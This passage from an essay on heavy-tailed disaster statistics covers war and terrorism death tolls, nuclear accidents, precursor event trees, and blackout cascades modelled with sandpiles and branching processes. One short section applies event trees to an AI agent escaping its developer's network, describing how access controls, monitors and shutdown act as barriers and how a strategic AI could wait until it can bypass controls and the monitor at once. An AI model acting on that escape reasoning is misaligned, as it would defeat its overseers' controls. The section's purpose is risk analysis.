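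They also forecast the chance of another attack this large in 2012–2021. If attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance was 19–46%, depending on the tail model. At 400 a year it was 4–12%, and at 10,000 a year it was 64–94%. The forecast therefore depended more on the number of attacks, which a severity distribution does not predict, than on the choice between a lognormal and a power law.

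*Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* uses the sizes of individual events in some conflicts since 1989 to predict the pattern in others. A fairly narrow range of power laws predicts most of them well. The paper concludes that no modern conflict is limited to small events, even if it has produced only small ones for a long time. Predicting one conflict from others is a harder test than fitting a curve to one pooled record, but the conclusion is still an extrapolation for conflicts that have stayed small.

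### Wars between states and the long peace

The tail for wars is much heavier than the tail for terrorism. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The procedure set the threshold at 7,061 deaths, leaving 51 wars in the tail. The density exponent was 1.53 ± 0.07, so a = 0.53 ± 0.07, and the fit easily passed the simulation test, with a p-value of 0.78.

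There have been few large interstate wars since 1945. Some scholars see this "long peace" as proof that the world has changed, and credit democracy, trade and alliances. To test this, Clauset simulated histories in which nothing had changed, keeping the start dates of the 95 wars but giving each a size drawn at random from the sizes of the actual wars. A war counted as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Five such wars occurred from 1940 to 2003, and 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least that long and that peaceful. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914–1939, when ten large wars began.

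*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) estimates that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Even if there were no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

Such a long wait also means that the risk of a large war could have fallen by a fair amount in 1945 without Clauset's method detecting it. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies using other methods that put possible turning points for interstate wars at 1950 and 1965. If those studies are right, a tail fitted to the whole period since 1823 exaggerates the present danger. Part of the disagreement is over units. Dividing deaths by world population nearly always makes war appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset uses absolute numbers and doubts that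 the violence of a war grows in proportion to population.

Small and large wars can fall on the same curve without having the same causes. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence of shared causes in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. For civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008, they divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. Tenfold and even hundredfold increases were about as common as equally large decreases. When they simulated civil wars by multiplying such factors year after year, they reproduced the real spread of sizes. Without escalation, the simulated wars did not get large enough.

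On this evidence, large wars are mostly small wars that escalated, as the one-tail model requires. But civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, so extrapolating from smaller ones would predict too many very large ones. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in interstate wars, although they had only 18 that lasted more than a year. To match the sizes of interstate wars over the past 200 years, they also had to raise the intensity of fighting in the model.

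### When nobody can lose more than everyone

Taken literally, an exponent of 0.53 means that the average war kills an infinite number of people, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties and found ξ = 1.50 ± 0.12, so a is about 0.67, which also implies an infinite mean.

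They could have cut the curve off at the world's population, but then the standard formulas for heavy tails would no longer apply. Instead they stretched the scale. If H is the world's population (7.2 billion in 2015) and L is the threshold, they replace each death toll y with

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

This hardly changes the death tolls of ordinary wars. A toll of 73 million, their figure for the Second World War, becomes about 73.4 million. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and that of a war that killed 99% would rise from 7.1 billion to about 33 billion. The largest possible toll, H, becomes infinity. Since z has no upper limit, they can fit an ordinary heavy tail to it, convert the result back into deaths, and get a finite average.

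They call this the shadow mean. To estimate it, they first scaled the death tolls of past wars to today's population, so a war that killed 1% of humanity in the year 800 counts as 72 million deaths. Among conflicts above 145,000 deaths on that scale, the recorded average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other thresholds, the shadow mean is 1.85 to 2.9 times the recorded average. The recorded average is too low because the rare wars that would raise it most have not happened yet.

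The shadow mean depends little on the exact population, rising only to about 40 million with H at nine billion. It depends far more on the assumption that the same tail continues up to H. The worst conflict in the data, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the people then alive. With the fitted values, more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share than that. The correction makes the mean finite, but it cannot establish whether such wars would follow the fitted tail.

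### Why extrapolation was defensible here

The table puts the main results in survival form. The per-population row uses the wars from 1816 to 1980 that Newman plotted.

| Record | Events | Threshold for the tail | Published figure | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | 13,274 | 10 deaths | Density exponent 2.4 | 1.4 ± 0.1 |
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 95 | 7,061 battle deaths | Density exponent 1.53 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
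| Wars by deaths per 10,000 people, 1816–1980 | 115 | 2.1 | Density exponent 1.7 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Conflicts of the past 2,000 years | 565 | 25,000 casualties | ξ = 1.50 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |

Terrorism is the best case for extrapolation because there are so many attacks. Hundreds of them killed ten people or more, with death tolls up to about 500, and these data were enough to rule out an exponential tail. The remaining models give estimates of how often an attack kills 2,749 people that differ by a factor of three or four. With only 100 attacks, the data might not have ruled out the exponential, and the estimates could have ranged from about one in three to practically zero.

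It also helped that everyone agreed on what to count. Historians dispute the death tolls of old wars, and estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. But such errors have a limited effect because the formula uses logarithms. If one of Clauset's 51 wars killed four times as many people as recorded, a falls by less than 0.01. When Cirillo and Taleb picked tolls at random between the lowest and highest estimates, their exponent barely changed. Deciding what counts as one war is harder, since historians group decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions.

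The records also already included very large events, such as the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. Clauset puts the chance of at least one interstate war that size in a century at 43%, if the risk has not changed. The fitted line gives a similar figure. About 54% of the wars are in the tail, and 1.6% of those should be as large as the Second World War, which is roughly one war in 115. Since a new war starts every 1.91 years on average, the chance per century is 37%. The fitted line also implies that wars ten times as deadly should happen about 30% as often, but the records contain no wars of that size to check this against, and no record could include a war that killed everyone.

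## Nuclear accidents larger than the tail predicts

The records of wars and terrorist attacks give little reason to think that the largest events have a separate cause. Civil nuclear power is the best-known case where they might. Two accidents, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, account for most of the total cost of the industry's accidents, and Sornette and several colleagues think the worst accidents form a separate population.

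### What the accidents cost

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) searched English-language papers, official filings and newspapers for accidents at power plants and elsewhere in the nuclear fuel cycle, including mines and enrichment plants. They counted any unintended event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and found 174 from 1946 to 2014. To compare them, they gave each one a cost in 2013 dollars that included destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. They fitted tails only to accidents that cost at least $20 million, because many smaller ones go unreported.

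*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) describes 216 accidents, of which 104 cost at least $20 million. Chernobyl and Fukushima make up 84% of the total cost. The University of Sussex puts the combined cost of those two accidents at $425 billion, including $166 billion for Fukushima. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette revised the data before the final version of the paper came out.

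Nuclear accidents have become much less frequent. In the 2015 analysis, the fitted rate falls from about 16 accidents per 1,000 reactors a year in 1970 to two or three in 2014. Much of the drop came after Chernobyl, and the rate has been roughly stable since.

The severity distribution changed earlier, around the time of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became far heavier. It fell off exponentially before 1980 and has since followed a power law with exponent a between 0.5 and 0.6. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents, and raise the possibility that better control of small failures led to more extreme ones. They also think operators began to report more small accidents, which would by itself lower the median.

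Extending the severity curve for nuclear accidents before 1980 would have put the chance of one as large as Fukushima at practically zero. By contrast, the terrorist attacks before 2001 already implied that one as large as 11 September was a realistic possibility.

In the final version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) estimate that the chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima would reach 50% in 60 to 150 years, and the chance of one as costly as Three Mile Island would reach 50% in 10 to 20 years. These estimates do not account for any safety improvements made because of Fukushima.

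The estimate is very sensitive to the tail exponent, a. With 388 reactors and 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, slightly more than one accident a year costs $20 million or more. If a is 0.55, about one in 143 of these should cost at least as much as Fukushima, and the chance of at least one such accident reaches 50% after 85 years. This takes 54 years if a is 0.5 and 134 years if a is 0.6.

Because the exponent a is below 1, the average cost depends on how large an accident can get. The 2015 fit implies an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident could cost more than Fukushima, and about $20 billion a year if the limit were 100 times higher.

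### Testing for a dragon king

An ordinary power law this heavy produces much the same dominance by two accidents, so their dominance is not proof of a dragon king. With a = 0.55, the largest event should account for roughly 45% of the total cost, and Chernobyl accounts for about 51%.

A proper test fits the tail without the suspected outliers, then calculates how improbable they would be under that fit. Leaving them in can make the fitted tail so heavy that they look normal. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) discusses a version of this problem called masking, in which one outlier makes another harder to detect. But deleting the suspected outliers altogether would make the fitted tail too thin, so even ordinary large events would look like outliers. The 2015 nuclear study therefore used the fact that the suspected outliers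 were larger than every other accident, but not how much larger.

It applied this to the amount of radiation released, measured on the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, where each extra unit means ten times as much radiation. Fifteen accidents scored above 3.5. On the fitted curve, the number of accidents roughly halves with each unit. Four of the fifteen were much larger than the curve predicts: Kyshtym in the Soviet Union (1957) at 7.3, Fukushima at 7.5, Three Mile Island at 7.9 and Chernobyl at 8.0. None scored between about 5 and 7.

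Under the fitted curve, about 6.5% of accidents above 3.5 should reach 7.3, or about one in fifteen. The chance that four or more out of fifteen would do so is about 1.3%.

Wheatley and colleagues compared a single exponential curve in magnitude with a mixture of that curve and a separate cluster of disasters. The mixture fitted better, with a p-value of 0.04. Under the mixture, each of the four accidents had at least a 94% chance of belonging to the cluster. The evidence from costs was weaker. For the three costliest accidents since 1980, the p-values were around 0.1, and the three still seemed to follow a straight line on a plot.

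The study allowed for a dragon king in costs by making the tail heavier above $1.1 billion. At a rate of 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, this raises the annual chance of a loss as large as Fukushima from 0.8% to 1.3%. The change is small because the fit already includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Whether events come from one population or two matters far more when the record does not yet contain a disaster.

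### Whether dragon kings give warning

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that dragon kings have their own mechanism, often a tipping point at which a system changes its behaviour. He opposes the view that nothing distinguishes an extreme event in advance. On that view, as *Prediction* (2010) describes it, a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop growing. If Sornette is right, someone monitoring the system might see the tipping point coming.

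A separate mechanism could plausibly produce the largest reactor accidents. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so a plant that loses its cooling for long enough can melt its core and release a large part of the radioactive material inside. A leaking pipe releases very little, so few accidents might fall between these two sizes.

The claim about prediction rests mostly on evidence from other fields. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. These successes are hard to judge without knowing how many of the group's warnings proved false. The group looks for prices that grow ever faster as buyers copy one another. Anyone can follow prices daily, but reactors have no equivalent measure. In *Dragon-kings* (2012), Sornette and Ouillon see clear evidence of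 dragon kings in many systems but call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are so scarce.

### How much depends on a few accidents

The fitted curve for radiation has a wide margin of error. If the true rate of decline is one standard error lower than the estimate, the chance of four or more accidents at 7.3 or above rises from 1.3% to about 36%.

Two of the four accidents are also questionable. Kyshtym was at a Soviet weapons site, and Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* that including weapons facilities in the history of commercial core damage is misleading, because they operated under very different conditions. Three Mile Island's score implies that it released about 80% as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. Yet in the 2018 database, its estimated cost to public health and the wider public is about $0.1 billion,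 compared with at least $176 billion for Chernobyl. Either the release figure is too high or total radioactivity is a poor guide to harm.

The researchers also chose the outliers after looking at the data. They used a model with a tight cluster because they could see one on the plot, and the p-value of 0.04 isn't adjusted for that choice. An analyst who tests for one outlier, then two, and so on up to five, each at the 5% level, could have up to a 23% chance of a false positive if the tests were independent. Wheatley and Sornette recognize this risk and recommend repeating the test with different numbers of events in the tail and accepting an outlier only if several consecutive tests agree. They also found that the tests are highly sensitive to the assumed shape of the main distribution.

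The cost estimates are no more reliable. Chernobyl's cost was $32 billion in the 2015 version and about $259 billion in the final one, which changes how unusual the largest accidents look. If the third-costliest accident since 1980 stays at its 2015 figure of $15.5 billion, the second-costliest was about twice as expensive as the third before the revision and nearly 11 times as expensive after it. Under a power law with a = 0.55, a gap at least as large as the original one should occur 45% of the time, and a gap at least as large as the revised one only 7% of the time.

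The 2018 database included costs to the rest of the industry. This raised the cost of Three Mile Island from $2.8 billion in the 2015 data to $110–225 billion, mostly because regulators around the world required expensive safety upgrades. With these costs included, there are three giant accidents, and the next most costly, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, cost $32–54 billion. Three Mile Island is therefore a dragon king only if the safety upgrades count as damage.

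Leaving small accidents out of the data can also make a tail look heavier than it is. Since 1980, North America has had about three times as many recorded accidents per reactor as Western Europe. Some of that difference may be real, but a search of English-language sources would probably find more accidents in North America even if the true rates were the same.

The official severity scale, the International Nuclear Event Scale, runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the last. In the 2015 data, cost rises only about 2.7 times per level, and accidents at levels 3 and 4 cost much the same. On that trend, Fukushima's cost would put it at level 10.6. The comparison is partly unfair because the scale does not measure money, but a scale with a top level cannot show how far the worst events exceed the rest. The scale also underrates near misses. Wheatley and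 colleagues point out that an event with a better than 10% chance of becoming a level 7 disaster can score at most 3 if luck prevents the disaster.

The evidence that nuclear disasters form a separate population is therefore suggestive, and it rests at least as much on the physics of meltdowns as on the statistics. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) reports a similar dragon-king regime in a much larger set of near misses. This helps address the small sample of accidents, although the finding comes from the same circle of researchers.

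### Calculating how close an event came to disaster

Another way to use a small record of accidents is to study near misses. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event that completes part of a sequence leading to core damage. The programme's analysts calculate the probability that an actual event at a power plant would have led to core damage.

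They use an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Take a simplified plant that loses its outside electricity supply. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, use data that imply 0.031 such losses per reactor per year, or one every 32 years. Suppose the plant has three barriers, any one of which prevents core damage:

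- Emergency generators, which fail 1% of the time.
- A steam-driven cooling pump, which fails 5% of the time.
- Staff who restore outside power before the core overheats, and who fail 20% of the time.

These three failure rates are invented. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of core damage after a loss of power is the product of the rates, or one in 10,000. When analysts examine an actual event, they set the failure probability to 1 for each barrier that failed and keep the usual rates for the barriers that worked, because those could have failed too.

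| What happened | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Power lost, all barriers worked | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Power lost, generators failed | 0.05 × 0.2 | 1 in 100 |
| Power lost, generators and pump failed | 0.2 | 1 in 5 |
| Power never lost, but generators broken for 30 days | 0.031 × 30/365 × (0.01 − 0.0001) | 1 in 40,000 |

The last row is the extra risk from the broken generators. No accident had begun, but a loss of power in those 30 days would have been 100 times as dangerous as usual. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), broken equipment counts as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the chance of core damage. An event is a "significant precursor" if that figure reaches one in 1,000. Precursors are often mundane faults, such as a 2024 oil leak the NRC lists from an emergency generator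 at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, which it traced to a failed gasket.

Adding up these probabilities estimates the expected number of core-damage accidents. For example, ten precursors that each had a 1-in-100 chance of leading to core damage and 1,000 that each had a 1-in-10,000 chance add up to 0.2 accidents. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, did this for US reactors since 1980 and got about one accident per 17,000 reactor-years, roughly 100 times lower than the rate before Three Mile Island. Counting actual core melts worldwide gives five in 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000, with a 95% interval that spans a factor of ten. The precursor estimate is more precise because it uses hundreds of events, and it can show improvement even in a period with no accidents.

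An event tree for core damage does not estimate the cost of that damage, so Wheatley and colleagues had to use past accidents. They assumed $100 billion per accident and a cautious rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, which gives an expected loss of $10 million per reactor per year. The power law from 2015, cut off at the cost of Fukushima, gives about $4 million. The two estimates are fairly close, given how different the methods are.

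### When the barriers fail together

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose one loss of power in 1,000 comes from a flood that also disables the generators and the pump and keeps staff from restoring power. The chance of core damage after a loss of power then rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900, and nearly all of it comes from floods. Analysts who tested each barrier separately would miss this. Ayoub and colleagues assume that shared causes account for 2–20% of the failures within a safety system and a much smaller share of failures across several systems at once.

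Fukushima was a failure of this kind. The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring plant about 10 kilometres away, but one of its outside power lines survived, and its staff prevented core damage. Daini would be a minor event on a plot of severity, even though an event tree would place it close to a disaster.

The trees can also miss whole sequences. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC's models did not capture 30% of US precursors from 2000 to 2010. Still, such sequences may show up in small accidents before they cause a large one. The 2018 database identifies a forerunner for each of the three major accidents. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one did at Three Mile Island two years later. A fuel failure at Leningrad in 1975 preceded Chernobyl, and a flood at Blayais in France in 1999 preceded Fukushima. These cases suggest that even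 if disasters form a separate population, engineers can see their causes beforehand by studying how accidents happen as well as how much harm they do, although it is easy to find a resemblance afterwards among about 900 events.

### Which of these an AI event tree would have

Analysts could rate the AI agent that escapes for an hour and harms nobody better with an event tree than with a severity scale. The seriousness of the escape depends on how many barriers the agent got through and how likely the remaining ones were to hold. To estimate this, analysts would need a known sequence of failures and a measured failure rate for each barrier.

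For AI, the early part of the sequence is fairly easy to write down. An agent tries to copy itself out of its developer's network. Access controls may block it, a monitor may flag the attempt, and staff may shut the agent down. Developers can measure some of the failure rates by staging many attempts and counting how many get past each barrier. They can also count how often their agents try something similar in ordinary use.

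Engineers know from physics what happens to a reactor core without cooling, but nobody has observed the steps from an escaped AI agent to thousands of deaths, so there are no failure rates for the barriers along the way. The rates measured for earlier steps may not hold for new models. Nuclear analysts can pool data from thousands of reactor-years of similar designs, whereas a new AI model may behave differently from the last one and get past a monitor that caught its predecessor.

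Dependence between barriers is also worse if the AI is strategic. Suppose access controls and the monitor each fail 1% of the time, and the shutdown fails 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. But if the AI waits until it has found a way past both the controls and the monitor, only the shutdown can stop it, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Equipment such as a cooling pump cannot time its failures this way, so precursor analysis is better suited to AI accidents that come from carelessness or error than to the deliberate takeover Bostrom describes, unless the tests of each barrier include an AI that can choose when to act.

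## How blackouts come in every size

Engineers try to make a reactor's barriers fail independently, but in a power grid each failure makes the next one more likely. When a transmission line shuts down, the power it carried shifts to other lines, and any that become overloaded shut down too. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) gives two examples. A cascade in August 1996 cut off 7.5 million customers in north-western America, and another in August 2003 cut off 50 million people in eight US states and two Canadian provinces. Most blackouts are far smaller, but they can start the same way, for instance when a line touches an untrimmed tree.

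Cascades can give the distribution of blackout sizes a much heavier tail than independent failures would. If failures were independent, the chance of many at once would fall exponentially with their number, and huge blackouts would practically never happen.

### The sandpile

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, used a simplified pile of sand to explain how a system could produce cascades of every size without anyone tuning it. The pile is a square grid with a number at each site, which we can think of as a count of grains. A site with more than three grains topples, passing one grain to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that now has more than three also topples. Grains that cross the edge leave the pile.

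Suppose someone drops grains on an empty grid, one at a time at random sites. At first, most of them stay where they land. As the grid fills, more sites hold three grains, and a grain that lands on one of these starts an avalanche. If every site held three, a single grain could topple most of the pile and send a lot of sand over the edge. So the pile stops filling before that point, when the sites that are ready to topple form clusters of many sizes. An avalanche can then involve one site or thousands, depending on where the grain lands.

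The pile must have some large avalanches, because grains have to leave as fast as they arrive. On a grid 100 sites wide, a grain moving randomly one step at a time takes about 1,400 steps on average to reach the edge. Each toppling moves four grains by one step, so each new grain has to set off about 350 topplings on average. Since many grains set off none, some must set off thousands.

Bak and colleagues started with piles that were much too steep, let them collapse until they came to rest, and then disturbed single sites. On a grid 50 sites wide, avalanche sizes followed a power law over about a hundredfold range, with roughly the same number of avalanches in each tenfold band. In three dimensions, the tail exponent a was about 0.35. The largest avalanches were rarer than a power law would imply because the pile was too small for them.

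They called this self-organized criticality. A system is critical when it is at the boundary between a state in which disturbances die out and one in which they spread without limit. Most physical systems reach such a boundary only if someone sets the temperature or some other quantity exactly right, but the sandpile reaches it by itself.

### Failures that cause more failures

A branching process is a simpler model of a cascade. One part fails and directly causes a random number of further failures, each of which does the same, independently of the others. The branching ratio, r, is the average number of failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes r others on average, those cause r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the average cascade has 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) failures, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 20 when r is 0.95.

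To get the whole distribution, we also need to know how the number of further failures varies. The usual choice is a Poisson distribution, which applies when each failure has a small chance of triggering each of many other parts. The probability that a cascade has exactly n failures is then

P(n) = e^(−rn) (rn)^(n−1) / n!

For large n, Stirling's approximation for n! turns this into

P(n) ≈ n^(−3/2) e^(−n/n\*) / (r√(2π)), where n\* = 1/(r − 1 − ln r).

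The first factor is a power law with a density exponent of 3/2, so the tail exponent a is 1/2. The second factor is close to 1 until n approaches the cutoff n\*, then falls exponentially. The cutoff is about 5 when r is 0.5 and about 770 when r is 0.95. Near r = 1, the cutoff is roughly 2/(1 − r)², so halving 1 − r doubles the average cascade size and quadruples the cutoff.

The table shows what to expect from 1,000 cascades.

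| Branching ratio r | Average size | Single failures | 10 or more | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 607 | 14 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 449 | 123 | 1.4 | effectively 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 387 | 221 | 41 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 372 | 251 | 71 | 17 |

Small cascades are about equally common in the last two rows, but those with 1,000 or more failures are about 11 times as common when r is 0.99. An analyst who looked only at the share of single failures would need about 4,000 cascades to tell the two rows apart.

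Estimating r directly is much easier. It is the number of failures caused by other failures, divided by the total number of failures. If 1,000 cascades contain 20,000 failures, all but the first failure in each cascade were caused by another, so r is about 19,000/20,000, or 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.007. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, say that a year of outage data from one large utility is enough to estimate how far failures spread. (This is David Newman, not the Newman who surveyed power laws.) The estimate can predict large cascades only if r stays the same as a cascade grows, which is doubtful for a grid because each failure adds load to the remaining lines.

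When r is above 1, some cascades continue until they run out of parts. If r is 1.01, about one cascade in 50 does this, and the other 49 follow the same distribution as cascades with r = 0.99. An analyst with a record of 30 cascades has about a 55% chance of seeing only cascades that die out before then, and in that case would probably conclude that the system was just below the critical point instead of just above it.

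The grid model CASCADE, which Dobson and colleagues describe, shows this change as load increases. It has 1,000 identical parts with random initial loads, and whenever one fails, all the others take on a little more load. When the average load is 60% of a part's capacity, the number of failures has a roughly exponential tail. At 80%, it follows a power law over a wide range, with a ≈ 0.4. At 90%, there are no medium-sized cascades, and there is an 80% chance that every part fails. The same mechanism can therefore produce either a single tail or a gap, depending on the load.

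CASCADE is very crude, but Dobson and colleagues report a similar critical load in a more realistic simulation of a European grid with 1,000 nodes. At that load, blackout sizes followed a power law, and beyond it the average blackout grew sharply.

### What the records contain

Carreras, Newman and Dobson analysed blackouts on the North American transmission grid from 1984 to 2006. Utilities have to report a blackout if, for example, it cuts off more than 50,000 customers for an hour. The researchers used Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's procedure to fit separate power laws to blackouts on the Eastern and Western grids, which operate largely independently.

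| Grid | Measure of size | Blackouts in the tail | Tail exponent a | p-value of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Power lost | 102 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Eastern | Power lost | 204 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Western | Customers cut off | 70 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Eastern | Customers cut off | 153 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.37 |

These exponents are all close to 1. In the Western data, for example, 441 of every 1,000 blackouts exceed 500 megawatts and 45 exceed 5,000. A blackout's cost probably rises faster than its size, because larger blackouts also last longer. On that assumption, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts account for about 12 times as much expected cost as those between 100 and 1,000.

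Average blackout size is a poor summary of such data. Carreras and colleagues estimate that the true average for Western blackouts above 100 megawatts is about 1,500 megawatts, but a one-year average would fall within 500 megawatts of that only 15% of the time. A ten-year average would do so only slightly more than half the time.

The power-law fit for power lost on the Eastern grid fails the test, with a p-value below 0.1. Carreras and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of large blackouts in the Eastern data. But a small sample usually makes a power law harder to reject, and the Eastern fit had twice as many blackouts in its tail as the Western one, so the Eastern data may really not follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman also tested blackouts and could not rule out every alternative to a power law.

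The exponent is uncertain too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman estimated it at 1.3 for the number of customers cut off, using 18 years of data and a threshold of 230,000 customers. Carreras and colleagues got 0.82 for North America as a whole, using more years of data and a lower threshold. With an exponent of 0.82, about one in 77 blackouts above the threshold should be at least 200 times the threshold, compared with about one in 1,000 with an exponent of 1.3.

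The largest Western blackout on record, in August 1996, cut off about 30,000 megawatts, while a blackout of the whole Western grid would cut off about 150,000. Neither the Western nor the Eastern grid has ever failed completely or almost completely. Carreras and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a blackout is just too rare to have happened yet or extremely unlikely. Theory allows for both. A branching ratio safely below 1 cuts off the tail before it reaches the whole grid, while a higher ratio can make total failure more likely than the power law predicts. The records support a continuous tail over a factor of about 100 in blackout size, but they don't show how large a blackout can get.

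### Why a grid might stay near the critical point

A grid's load could settle at many levels, so something must keep it near the one that produces a power law. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) suggested that rising demand and engineers' repairs keep it there. Demand for electricity grew by about 2% a year, which gradually used up the spare capacity, much as new grains steepen a sandpile. Blackouts then led engineers to strengthen the lines involved. A weak grid has many blackouts and so gets many upgrades. Once these have made it strong, both become rare until growing demand weakens it again.

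The group built this into a simulation called OPA. In each round, random lines fail, the simulation reroutes the power, and overloaded lines may then fail too. Demand then rises slightly, and lines involved in a blackout get a little more capacity. The average load on the lines settled at about 70% of their limits, though no one had chosen that figure. When the simulation also added generators in step with demand and line upgrades, blackout sizes followed a power law over part of their range, much like the North American data.

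Real blackout records offer some support. In 2004 the group examined 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998, about half of which started with bad weather. Leaving those out hardly changed the shape of the distribution, as we would expect if a blackout's size depends more on the state of the grid than on what starts it. The distribution also closely matched that of avalanches in a sandpile simulation, but the group rescaled the curves first, and many different processes produce heavy tails of similar shape.

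A better test is whether past blackouts affect later ones, as they should if upgrades play such a large part. The researchers measured this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 if a series has no long-term memory and higher if large values tend to follow large values. It was about 0.6 in the first 15 years of data. With the longer record, Carreras and colleagues found 0.60 to 0.62 for the Eastern grid but only 0.46 to 0.53 for the Western one. These values suggest some memory in the East and little or none in the West, where the power law fits better.

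Weron and Simonsen questioned the sandpile account in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, partly because the times between blackouts did not follow the expected exponential distribution. Carreras and colleagues replied that this mismatch arose because the rate of blackouts had changed slowly over the years, and that the times between blackouts reflect what starts them, not how they spread. Their reply answers the objection but does not provide evidence for self-organization. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) still finds too little statistical evidence that real grids organize themselves, and describes CASCADE as too simple to be a credible explanation.

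The theory also depends on conditions that a real grid only partly meets. According to *How self-organized criticality works*, a sandpile reaches the critical point when grains arrive very slowly compared with the speed of an avalanche, and toppling destroys no sand. Demand does grow slowly compared with a blackout, which spreads in less than a day. But grid operators can stop a cascade by cutting off some customers, which is like removing sand from the middle of the pile.

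### How preventing small blackouts can backfire

If the theory is right, engineers could make large blackouts more common by preventing small ones. Dobson and colleagues describe a test of this in OPA, on a standard 118-node network. The researchers stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, as if operators had become better at handling minor trouble. Small outages became rarer, but once the simulated grid had adjusted, there were more large outages than before.

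In OPA, lines get extra capacity only after a blackout, so preventing small blackouts also prevents the upgrades that would have followed them. Demand keeps growing, more lines run close to their limits, and a disturbance that does get past the operators spreads further. Dobson and colleagues compare this to forests, where putting out every small fire lets brush build up for a larger one. The number of small failures can therefore be misleading even when small and large failures have the same cause. (When AI developers fix only the failures they can see, the danger is different, because it comes from the flaws that stay hidden.)

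This result comes from a simulation, and Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to the balance it assumes. Real engineers also upgrade lines after near misses and simulated failures, not just after blackouts. Some measures reduce blackouts of every size. Adding capacity everywhere would do so at first, but in OPA growing demand would eventually use it up.

### Power laws by design

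In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle explain how power laws can arise without a critical point. They consider a forest where sparks land more often in some places than in others. A forester who knows the pattern wants to keep as many trees standing as possible, but firebreaks take up space where trees could grow. The best plan uses firebreaks to divide the forest into small stands where sparks are common and large stands where they are rare. Most fires are then small, but occasionally a spark lands in a large stand and causes a large fire.

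A simple version shows why rarer fires are larger. Suppose fires start in a region with probability p, and each does damage 1/b, where b is the amount of firebreak there. The forester has a fixed total amount of firebreak and wants to minimize the sum of p/b over all regions. Moving firebreak between regions stops reducing the sum once p/b² is the same everywhere, so b should be proportional to the square root of p. A region where fires start 100 times less often should get a tenth as much firebreak, and its fires will be ten times as large.

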